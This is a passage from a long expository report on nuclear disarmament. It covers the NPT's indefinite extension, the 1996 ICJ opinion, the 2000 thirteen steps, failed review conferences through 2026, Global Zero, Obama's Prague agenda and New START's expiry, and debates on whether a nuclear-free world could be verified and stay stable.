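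The main argument for making the treaty permanent is that a fixed term could have ended it. Du Preez notes that with a 25-year extension, the 2022 review conference would have had to decide on the next renewal, and it could not even agree on a final document. He accepts that permanence "eroded the leverage" in Article X but suspects that renewal might have been impossible.

The threat to let the treaty lapse was also weaker than it looked, because the countries making it would have been among the first to suffer. Their neighbours would have been free to build nuclear weapons, and most international inspections would have lost their legal basis. Even so, the concessions of early 1995 suggest that the nuclear-weapon states were willing to give something up to avoid uncertainty. They finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, as promised, although China and France carried out more tests first.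 No later conference has put them under comparable pressure. A dissatisfied party can still withdraw on its own, but others would immediately suspect it of wanting a bomb.

### The International Court of Justice

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments urged the court not to answer, arguing partly that an opinion might harm disarmament negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The court still issued an advisory opinion on 8 July 1996. Such opinions carry legal authority but do not bind governments.

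In the International Court of Justice's (1996) opinion, all fourteen judges agreed that international law contains no specific authorisation to threaten or use nuclear weapons, and that any threat or use must respect the UN Charter's limits on force and the laws of war. They found, by eleven votes to three, that international law contains no comprehensive prohibition either.

The judges split seven to seven on the central question, and the court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie with his casting vote. The court held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war, but it could not decide whether doing so would be lawful "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when the survival of a state was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters apparently wanted a stricter ruling, since they had also rejected the finding that there was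 no comprehensive prohibition of nuclear weapons.

The judges found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations, a point the General Assembly had not raised. Article VI mentions only pursuing negotiations, but the court reasoned that it creates an obligation to achieve "a precise result", so a government could not satisfy it by negotiating for ever. The court set no date, did not accuse any state of a breach, and declined to rule on the policy of deterrence.

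The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce this obligation in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so the other six cases never began. On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed the three remaining cases without examining the merits, because the Marshall Islands had not shown that it was in a legal dispute with those countries before it sued. The judges divided eight to eight in the British case, and the president again cast the deciding vote, according to the court's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016). The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's summary, *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear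 weapons cases*.

A country could in principle have avoided that problem by stating its complaint clearly before suing. But in 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction, and it now excludes cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and take part. No international court has ruled on whether any of the five has complied with Article VI.

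### The thirteen steps of 2000

At the 2000 review conference the five nuclear-weapon states accepted a much more detailed programme of thirteen "practical steps", among them an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. They had negotiated it with the New Agenda Coalition, a group of countries including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa, in private talks moderated by a Norwegian diplomat. Like the principles of 1995, the steps were politically but not legally binding.

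| Step | Commitment | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bring the test-ban treaty into force | Not done. The United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| 2 | Carry out no test explosions in the meantime | Largely kept. None of the five had announced a test by the 2026 conference, though Washington accuses China of one in 2020 |
| 3 | Negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, aiming to finish within five years | Never begun. Pakistan has been the main opponent since 2009 |
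| 4 | Set up a body on nuclear disarmament in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva | Discussion groups since 2018, but no negotiations |
| 5 and 6 | Make reductions irreversible, and undertake to eliminate all arsenals | Reaffirmed in 2010, but none of the five has a plan for elimination |
| 7 | Bring the START II treaty into force, conclude START III and preserve the ABM Treaty | Dropped. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia then abandoned START II |
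| 8 | Let the IAEA verify surplus American and Russian weapon material | Dropped. The two countries and the IAEA ended the project in 2002 without applying it |
| 9 | Make further cuts, disclose more, lower alert levels and rely less on nuclear weapons | Partly done. Arsenals shrank, but many warheads remain on high alert, and Britain and France now disclose less |
| 10 | Put surplus fissile material under inspection and dispose of it | Partly done. Russia suspended a plutonium-disposal agreement with the United States in 2016 and left it in 2025 |
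| 11 | Reaffirm general and complete disarmament as the ultimate goal | A statement of principle |
| 12 | Report regularly on progress | Partly done. The five submitted reports in a common format in 2014 |
| 13 | Develop ways to verify disarmament | Research continues |

Much of the programme collapsed within two years. President George W. Bush's administration opposed the test-ban treaty, and in 2002 it told the other parties that it no longer supported some of the steps. START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the most tempting targets for a first strike. In its place, Bush and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed a short treaty limiting each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The new treaty had no inspection system of its own and did not require either country to destroy any warheads.

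Governments did best on steps they could take alone, such as retiring weapons they no longer wanted. They mostly failed at steps that needed a treaty or outside inspectors, and those steps would have made the cuts hard to reverse.

### The step-by-step argument

The nuclear-weapon states deny that this record shows bad faith. They argue that disarmament has to proceed in steps, each leaving every country at least as secure as before. A test ban and an end to the production of fissile material would cap the arsenals. The United States and Russia would then make deeper cuts, the countries with smaller arsenals would join later, and inspectors would gain experience along the way. They also argue that countries keep nuclear weapons because they feel threatened, that setting a date for disarmament would do nothing about the threats, and that a government that disarmed on schedule while a rival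 cheated could make war more likely.

The argument has some support in texts that all the parties accepted. The principles of 1995 state that easing tension "substantially facilitated" disarmament, and the ninth of the thirteen steps asked for measures that promote stability and preserve the security of all. In 2018 the first Trump administration emphasized this idea more, proposing that countries begin by discussing how to create the conditions for disarmament.

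The reductions described earlier also fit the argument, since most came in the 1990s as relations between Washington and Moscow improved. But better relations, though they may be necessary for disarmament, were not sufficient. Nigeria's delegate observed in 1995 that the five were reluctant to abandon their nuclear doctrines even in that friendlier period. None of the five used the period to plan for the elimination of their nuclear weapons.

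The nuclear-weapon states also disagree about who should take the next step. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegate stressed that all five have duties under Article VI and proposed talks among them. China's delegate accused Washington of trying to shift its own "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Each can therefore justify waiting for someone else. The court's unanimous finding in 1996 contains no exception for periods of high tension, but nobody can compel the five to act on it.

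### How one state can block a conference

Governments bring these complaints to the review conferences, where in practice a final document needs the agreement of every state present. The rules of procedure allow a vote, with a two-thirds majority for matters of substance. According to UNIDIR, the conferences avoided voting mainly because the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, held back even though it had enough support to outvote the nuclear-weapon states. Those states would probably have ignored a document they had opposed. The parties therefore bargain over a weaker text that everyone might accept.

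On the last day, the conference president can formally propose a draft and force any objectors to block it in public. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, considers this one of the president's most formidable powers, since no delegation wants to take the blame alone. This pressure works less well on governments that care more about the disputed words than about their reputation. The consensus rule also favours states content with the status quo, because without a new document the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals and make no further promises. In 1995 the rule had helped critics of the nuclear-weapon states, who could demand something in return for avoiding a divisive vote.

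Only four of the eleven review conferences have agreed on a final document. In 2005 delegates spent more than two of their four weeks on the agenda and procedure, largely because the United States resisted references to the commitments of 2000. They produced nothing of substance. In 2010 they agreed on 22 disarmament actions and expressed concern about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, which helped prompt the conferences that preceded the 2017 prohibition treaty. They also called for a 2012 meeting on the Middle East zone, but it never took place. The United States blocked the 2015 document over a new proposal for such a meeting. Russia blocked the 2022 document because it referred to the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

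### The 2026 review conference

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel had begun their second round of attacks on Iran in less than a year. Its president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, circulated a 13-page draft early to leave more time for negotiation, and by the last day he had cut it to eight pages. The five nuclear-weapon states quarrelled in public but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their weapons or rely on them less.

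The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the passages that Viet deleted or weakened. They included criticism of states expanding or modernising their arsenals, and references to a successor to New START and to promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Viet also removed or weakened the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. In 1995 Algeria's delegate recorded that the main nuclear powers had "solemnly affirmed" much the same principle.

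The remaining disarmament language was mostly a call for "constructive dialogue" that might make later arms control talks easier. Despite American objections, supporters of the test-ban treaty kept a passage urging the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it.

Negotiations finally broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on Iran's internationally inspected nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus and that he would not put the draft forward, so neither government had to block it formally.

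The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. He then proposed adopting only the section on improving the review process, under which the five nuclear-weapon states would have discussed their national reports with other parties. Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

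Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, because regional disputes also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. Setting Iran aside might have produced a document, but hardly a strong one. Elbahtimy thinks other unresolved differences could also have blocked the draft, and saw little enthusiasm for it even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, points out that the draft would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010, including steps that governments had abandoned more than twenty years earlier.

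Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded governments that their legal obligations remained in force. She warned the nuclear-weapon states not to assume that other countries would keep their side of the treaty regardless. In November, six months after the 2026 review conference, Khotcholava (2026) found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. They will hold their next review conference in 2031.

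## Global Zero and the Prague agenda, 2007 to 2026

Two years after the failed review conference of 2005, former officials who had spent much of their careers running American nuclear policy brought abolition back into official politics. President Obama had adopted their goal by April 2009, but the one arms control treaty he signed with Russia made only modest cuts.

### The 2007 article

On 4 January 2007 the Wall Street Journal published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007), an article inspired by the Reykjavik summit. Two Republicans and two Democrats wrote it. George Shultz had been with Reagan at Reykjavik, William Perry had been Bill Clinton's defense secretary, Henry Kissinger had been secretary of state under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their experience made it hard for critics to dismiss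 any of them as naive about deterrence.

Shultz and colleagues accepted that nuclear weapons had been essential to security during the Cold War and that many states still had reason to deter one another, but they thought that relying on nuclear weapons to do so was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". North Korea had tested a bomb three months earlier, and Iran was enriching uranium. New nuclear-armed states would lack the safeguards against accidents and misjudgements that Washington and Moscow had developed over decades. Terrorists who obtained a bomb might have no territory to retaliate against, so deterrence would not work on them.

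Shultz and colleagues wanted the United States first to persuade the leaders of the other nuclear-armed states to make abolition a "joint enterprise". They also proposed eight measures. Governments would give leaders more warning time, keep shrinking all arsenals and eliminate short-range weapons designed for forward deployment, and the Senate would ratify the test-ban treaty. Governments would also secure all bomb-usable material, control uranium enrichment while guaranteeing fuel for reactors, stop producing fissile material for weapons, and try harder to settle the regional conflicts that lead states to want the bomb.

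Most of this was arms control, and much of it was already in the thirteen steps of 2000. The four men set no date for zero and did not explain how anyone would verify it. They argued that other countries would not see the measures as fair or urgent without the goal, and that nobody would think the goal realistic without the measures.

The article made abolition an acceptable subject for serving politicians. Gorbachev endorsed it within weeks, and in June 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, called for a vision of a world without nuclear weapons and practical steps towards it. *Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, a second article by Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2008), reported both responses and compared the goal of zero nuclear weapons to a mountaintop that nobody could yet see. Barack Obama and John McCain, the main candidates in the 2008 US presidential election, both spoke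 in favour of the goal.

### Global Zero's plan for 2030

Global Zero, a campaign that began in Paris in December 2008, wanted a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons by a set date. One of its founders was Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles. A hundred political, military, business and civic leaders signed its declaration calling for a binding, verifiable agreement, according to its launch statement (Global Zero, 2008).

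Scientific American's *No nukes* names Jimmy Carter, Gorbachev and the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu among the supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Leaders seek ban on nuclear weapons* (2008) adds a former Pakistani foreign minister, a retired head of the Indian air force, and Frank Carlucci, who in 1987 had advised Reagan to stop work on a world without ballistic missiles. Most of the politicians among them had left office, so they would never have to carry out what they were signing.

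The campaign also commissioned a poll in 21 countries. On average, 76 percent of respondents favoured an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons on a timetable. Support was 69 percent in Russia, 77 percent in the United States and 83 percent in China. However, the question described an agreement under which all countries would be monitored, so the poll measured support for abolition on the assumption that inspectors could detect cheating, which is one of the main things opponents doubt.

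In June 2009 a commission of former officials and military officers published the campaign's action plan. Global Zero (2009) divided the work into four phases and set ceilings on all warheads, including those in storage and those for short-range weapons.

| Phase | What the plan called for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 2010–2013 | The United States and Russia agree to cut to 1,000 warheads each by 2018, and the other nuclear-armed states avoid expanding | New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea expanded their arsenals |
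| 2. 2014–2018 | All nuclear-armed states ratify an accord. The two largest arsenals fall to 500 each by 2021. The others freeze until 2018 and then make proportional cuts | The nine never began negotiations. An international fuel bank, which the plan also wanted, opened in Kazakhstan in 2019 |
| 3. 2019–2023 | Governments negotiate and ratify a treaty on zero, with arsenals halving between 2021 and 2025 | The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and Russia suspended New START in 2023 |
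| 4. 2024–2030 | Every remaining warhead is dismantled by 2030 | New START expired in February 2026. The world had 12,187 warheads that January, and military stockpiles were growing |

By 2026 the American and Russian military stockpiles were each about four times the Global Zero plan's ceiling for 2018. China's stockpile of 620 warheads exceeded the plan's 2021 limit of 500 each for the United States and Russia. Even analysts who favoured deep cuts considered 500 ambitious. In 2011 James Acton devoted a whole Carnegie Endowment report to how the two countries could cut their arsenals tenfold to reach that number, with every other country at no more than half of it.

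The commission defended its timetable by pointing out that Washington and Moscow had retired and destroyed more than 40,000 warheads in the previous twenty years, about twice as many as the plan required. This showed that their factories could do the work. But most of those 40,000 had become surplus when the Cold War ended, while the plan required both countries to dismantle the weapons they most wanted to keep. The plan also assumed that Russia would raise its dismantling rate from 450 warheads a year to 1,500, but the rate has fallen.

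The rules for bringing the agreements into force were another weakness. The second-phase accord needed ratification by every nuclear-armed state, and the treaty on zero by every country capable of building the weapons. The commission had a good reason for requiring this, since no country would give up its last warheads while a rival stayed outside, but it meant that a single government, such as North Korea's, could have delayed or blocked either agreement. A similar rule has kept the test-ban treaty out of force since 1996.

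At the campaign's Paris summit, Dhanapala (2010), in *Building an International Commitment to Global Zero*, raised a different objection, that the plan had roles for nuclear-armed and nuclear-capable countries but none for the majority of countries, which are neither. Many of these other countries later negotiated the 2017 prohibition treaty without waiting for the nuclear-armed states.

### Obama's speech in Prague

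On 1 April 2009 Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, jointly committed their countries to achieving a world free of nuclear weapons. Four days later in Prague, hours after North Korea had launched a long-range rocket, Obama declared that the United States would seek such a world. He added that it would not happen quickly, "perhaps not in my lifetime". He was 47, so this allowed for a much longer wait than Global Zero's plan, which would be complete before he turned 70. He also promised that the United States would keep a safe, secure and effective arsenal as long as nuclear weapons existed.

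Obama's immediate agenda resembled the measures in the 2007 article. He wanted a new treaty with Russia, ratification of the test ban, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons and an international fuel bank. He also aimed to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* lists the new treaty, a smaller role for nuclear weapons in American policy and the first of a series of Nuclear Security Summits among the early results. Several countries gave up all their highly enriched uranium during the summit series, which ended in 2016. Obama never submitted the test-ban treaty to a Senate vote.

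On 24 September 2009, at a meeting that Obama chaired, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1887, in which it resolved to "create the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons". It called on countries outside the NPT to join the treaty and on its parties to fulfil Article VI, but most of the text dealt with preventing the spread of weapons and securing nuclear material. The resolution contained no warhead limits or deadline. The wording about conditions also suited the nuclear-weapon states, since they could argue that those conditions did not yet exist.

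### New START and the price of ratification

Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) sets out its three ceilings for each country, which applied from February 2018:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

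The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons. A bomber again counted as one warhead, even if it could carry sixteen or more. The ceiling of 800 made it harder for a country to deploy many extra missiles quickly, because it would have few spare launchers.

Under New START, each side could make eighteen short-notice inspections a year. On ten of them, at operational bases, inspectors could choose a missile and count its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones to hide their design as long as the number remained visible. Earlier treaties had assigned a standard number of warheads to each type of missile, and the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* says New START was the first to provide for counting them directly. The two governments also exchanged data on the location of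 their missiles, each of which had its own identification number.

New START's warhead limit was 30 percent below the 2,200 allowed by the treaty of 2002, but the actual cuts were smaller and mostly American. When New START entered into force, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads, already under the limit. The United States declared 1,800 and was down to 1,350 by February 2018. Russia mainly gained a ceiling on American forces and a reliable way to monitor them.

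The treaty needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In December 2009 all forty Republican senators and one independent had written to Obama that further cuts would be unwise without a programme to modernise the arsenal. Jon Kyl of Arizona led the bargaining for the Republicans. In 2010 the administration planned to spend about $80 billion over ten years on the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and in November it raised the figure to about $85 billion. FAS's *Nuclear Plan Shows Cuts and Massive Investments* puts the cost of extending the life of just three warhead types at about $10 billion through 2025. The Defense Department also expected to spend more than $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers.

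In January 2010 Shultz and the three other former officials published *How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent*, which argued for more investment in the weapons laboratories. They thought the United States needed greater confidence in each remaining warhead as it reduced the total, but the article also helped senators who wanted more spending in exchange for their votes.

The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour and Kyl against. As a condition of approval, it required Obama to certify that he intended to modernise or replace all three parts of the triad, and he certified this in February 2011. Earlier treaties with much larger cuts had passed much more easily, the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and START I by 93 to 6.

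### From suspension to expiry

The treaty worked well for most of a decade. Both countries met its limits by the 2018 deadline, and in February 2021 they extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed. By then inspections had stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) attributes the decision partly to problems with the treaty's implementation. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) interprets it as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage against American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits but stopped supplying data that would have helped confirm its compliance. In May 2023 the United States announced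 that it had 1,419 deployed warheads and urged Russia to publish its own figure, according to the Council for a Livable World.

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries observe the limits informally for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that on the day of expiry, 5 February 2026, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. American and Russian officials had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement in Abu Dhabi, which Moscow confirmed but Washington did not. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

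Neither country has announced exceeding the limits, but without inspections or data exchanges they have to rely on satellites and other intelligence to monitor each other. The United States could expand its deployed forces quickly. TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* lists the options, including loading extra warheads onto land-based and submarine missiles and restoring dozens of B-52 bombers to nuclear missions. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators that if the United States started a race to add warheads, Russia could add them faster.

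Talks on a replacement had still not started by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on reductions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). That morning Trump had told an interviewer that a country needed only about ten nuclear weapons, but that deep cuts were "a hard thing" for him to make.

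### Why the agenda stalled

The agenda was in trouble before the war in Ukraine. In June 2013 Obama proposed that the United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads by up to another third, to roughly 1,000 each. Russia did not take up the offer, and nine months later it annexed Crimea. The annexation ended any realistic chance that Moscow would reconsider, but it came too late to explain Russia's earlier lack of interest.

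Missile defence was one of Russia's main objections. New START's preamble recognised a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, but the treaty did not constrain American defence programmes. In 2009 Congress had urged Obama not to accept limits on missile defence, space systems or advanced conventional weapons, which were the subjects Russia most wanted to discuss. Missile defence had not always prevented agreement, since Russia signed the 2002 treaty even as the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty. But it matters more when arsenals are smaller, because a defence that could stop a few dozen warheads threatens an arsenal of 300 much more than one of 1,550. Trump's Golden Dome programme, announced in 2025, is meant to include interceptors in space and has revived the dispute that divided Reagan and Gorbachev.

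Russia also had weaker conventional forces than NATO, the reverse of the situation that had alarmed Thatcher in 1986. It relied on its large stock of short-range nuclear weapons to compensate, so abolition would have removed its main advantage and left the American one intact. When the Senate approved New START, it asked for negotiations on short-range weapons, but the talks never took place. In February 2026 the American under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". Each government thus wanted to limit the other's strengths while protecting its own, and neither offered a broader deal that might have covered both.

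Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made this worse. Washington broke off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability, and Putin used nuclear threats to discourage NATO from intervening. Russia's heavy battlefield losses gave its leaders another reason to value nuclear weapons.

China had perhaps 240 warheads when New START was signed, well under half its present number. It still insists that the United States and Russia cut their far larger arsenals first. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), this disparity gives China little motive to accept limits. American officials argue that a treaty with Russia alone is no longer adequate because the United States must deter both countries. That is a reason to include China in the next agreement, but a weak reason to refuse an informal one-year extension with Russia, which would not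 have prevented talks with China.

There may be a small opening. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons but did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump says China has asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building more. That would cut the U.S. stockpile by more than half.

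Domestic opposition limited what any American president could offer. After the 2010 vote, Obama had little prospect of finding 67 senators for a more ambitious treaty, and none for one that restricted missile defence. Moscow did not take up his 2013 proposal, which might well have failed in Washington too. In 2016 he considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but dropped the idea after cabinet members and allies objected.

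### Real cuts or cover for new weapons?

Supporters of the Prague agenda argue that the goal of abolition helped produce New START, improved the atmosphere at the 2010 review conference and made it easier to ask other countries to secure their nuclear material. Physics Today's *Obama's nuclear weapons agenda is on multiple rapid tracks* quotes Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calling the conference a surprising success. The conference agreed on a 64-point action plan covering disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy.

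Many disarmament campaigners are more critical and think the language of abolition reassured the public while the US government committed itself to a new generation of weapons. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that operating and modernising the American arsenal would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years. New START lasted fifteen years, but the Navy expects its new missile submarines to serve into the 2080s.

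There is little evidence that the goal of abolition had much effect on the size of the American arsenal. Under George W. Bush, who never endorsed abolition, the military stockpile fell from about 10,500 warheads to 5,300. Under Obama it fell from about 5,100 to 4,000. The comparison is not entirely fair to Obama, because Bush had more surplus weapons to retire, but it suggests that presidents could make large cuts without aiming for zero. The United States and Russia also had a practical reason to negotiate New START, since START I expired in December 2009 and its inspections ended with it.

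The charge of providing cover is also only partly right. The American submarines dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and a government that meant to keep submarines on patrol would eventually have had to replace them. Republicans would have demanded the money even if Obama had never spoken in Prague. But the ratification deal changed the politics, because a president committed to abolition formally promised to renew the whole triad, and Democrats who wanted the treaty had reason to accept the bill. The spending helped win ratification and has continued since the treaty ended.

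### What the campaigners want now

Global Zero has suspended its operations for lack of money, but its website remains online. The latest version of its plan, published there, moves the target date for eliminating nuclear weapons from 2030 to 2045. Russia and the United States would first cut to 1,100 warheads each, and then, with China, to 300. A treaty among all nine nuclear-armed states would take the remaining weapons out of service within two years. The campaign argues that prohibition by other countries cannot replace direct negotiations with those nine.

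The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn co-founded in 2001, has concentrated on more immediate measures. Before the treaty expired, *Statement from NTI President and CEO Christine E. Wormuth* urged Washington and Moscow to keep to its limits, resume exchanging data and revive the commission that handled disputes. Wormuth presented these steps as a way to build momentum for risk reduction that would include China.

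In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Kimball proposes a freeze that would also cover China, Britain and France. All five countries would stop enlarging their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing long-range missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. He is sceptical of the dialogue promised in Shenzhen because the five have talked regularly about nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament.

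## Could a world without nuclear weapons be verified and stay stable?

The former officials who revived the goal of abolition in 2007 argued about how to eliminate nuclear weapons and mostly assumed the world would be safer without them. Thomas Schelling was one of the few strategists to question that assumption. He had helped define arms control in 1961 and had won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he complained that strategists had spent half a century studying what keeps deterrence stable but had hardly begun to study whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable.

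### Schelling's "nervous world"

Abolition would remove the weapons but leave the knowledge, the trained staff and the laboratories. Schelling therefore wanted to know how many weapons each country could build, and how soon. The United States had taken about five years to produce its first two weapons. India, which had already built some, might need only a few weeks. He expected at least ten countries to keep plans for rearming at short notice and lists of their rivals' nuclear facilities to target.

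Schelling worried most about war, and wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." No country had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before it ended. If another major war looked likely, every government able to rearm would have to assume that its enemies were already doing so. The first to rearm could bomb the others' laboratories and stores of nuclear material while it built more weapons, threaten to bomb them unless they let its inspectors in, or try to kill their leaders. Each government could call this self-defence.

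Charles Glaser, a political scientist whom Schelling cited as another sceptic, had reached a similar conclusion in 2008. He argued that a country that cheated by hiding twenty warheads would have a monopoly if everyone else had none, whereas twenty extra warheads make no difference between two countries that each have a thousand safe from attack. Governments would accept that danger only if they trusted one another almost completely, and then they would already be so unlikely to fight that disarming would add little to their safety. It might even make them less safe, because leaders with no weapons in reserve would have to treat every small quarrel as a possible reason to rearm. Glaser preferred small arsenals, with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred warheads for the United States.

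Both arguments depend on how one judges the alternative, a world that keeps nuclear weapons. Schelling wanted to protect the "nuclear quiet" among the main powers, and in 2009 he saw no sign of an arms race between them. Glaser could think of no plausible dispute between the United States and Russia in which nuclear weapons would matter much. Since then, Putin has made nuclear threats over Ukraine, New START has expired and the world's military stockpiles have begun to grow. This weakens the case for keeping the weapons, but it also supports Glaser's doubt that countries should disarm because relations are good, since those good relations lasted only a few more years. His argument is weaker on accidents, theft and false alarms, which can happen even to countries that don't want to fight.

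### Could the ability to rebuild deter?

The journalist Jonathan Schell had argued that the same facts could support abolition. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, he proposed that countries dismantle their weapons but openly keep the ability to rebuild them. A government tempted to cheat would know it had little to gain, because its intended victims could soon have weapons too. Schelling accepted part of this argument. He thought former nuclear powers might deter one another by promising to respond promptly to any rearmament. In a crisis, they might even agree to rebuild small arsenals together, supervised by the inspectors who had been verifying their disarmament.

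A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that Schell's plan would leave the world living under nuclear deterrence. That is true, but the plan would add a long delay. Leaders today might have less than half an hour to respond to a missile warning. Under Schell's plan they would have weeks or months, and inspectors could raise the alarm in the meantime. Schelling imagined governments spending that time racing to rearm, whereas Schell hoped they would spend it backing down.

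Glaser's analysis helps to show when each of them would be right. Breakout, which means quickly building what an agreement forbids, is less tempting if:

- the rivals can rebuild at about the same speed
- they all rebuild slowly
- inspectors notice quickly
- an attacker cannot destroy the other side's means of rebuilding

If inspectors take four weeks to notice cheating, a country that builds one weapon a month gains a lead of about one weapon, while a country that builds ten a week gains forty. Slow production capacity is therefore safer, but a country that kept only one or two small plants would give its enemies an easy target.

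Countries would find it hard to ensure that they could all rearm at equal speed, because their civilian nuclear industries differ so much. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2025*, by Frieß, Kütt and colleagues, lists Russian uranium-enrichment plants with nearly seven times the capacity of those in the United States. These plants make reactor fuel, but the same kind of machine can make bomb material. Glaser also considered giving an international body a fairly large and secure nuclear force to confront a country that cheated. If each great power could veto its use, the force would be useless against any of them. Without a veto, each would fear that the others might combine against it.

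In 2008, George Perkovich and James Acton, then at the Carnegie Endowment, published a study of how governments could safely eliminate nuclear weapons. In *The Power of Abolition*, one of 17 replies to the study, Schell draws out their conditions. The United States, Russia and China would have to be in firm agreement. India would have to accept the enforcement arrangements, perhaps in return for a permanent Security Council seat with a veto. North Korea would have to disarm, Iran would have to keep to the rules, and Israel would have to face no threats to its existence.

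Schell complained that obstacles treated in this way become preconditions, so nobody ever begins. He wanted governments to commit to abolition and then deal with each obstacle as it came up. He argued that Russia and China would never let Iran build a bomb while they were giving up their own. He also noted that Perkovich and Acton had not asked what would happen if a great power cheated. If Russia rebuilt its weapons, other countries could stop it only by rebuilding theirs. Enforcement against the strongest countries thus depends on the same ability to rebuild weapons that worried Schelling.

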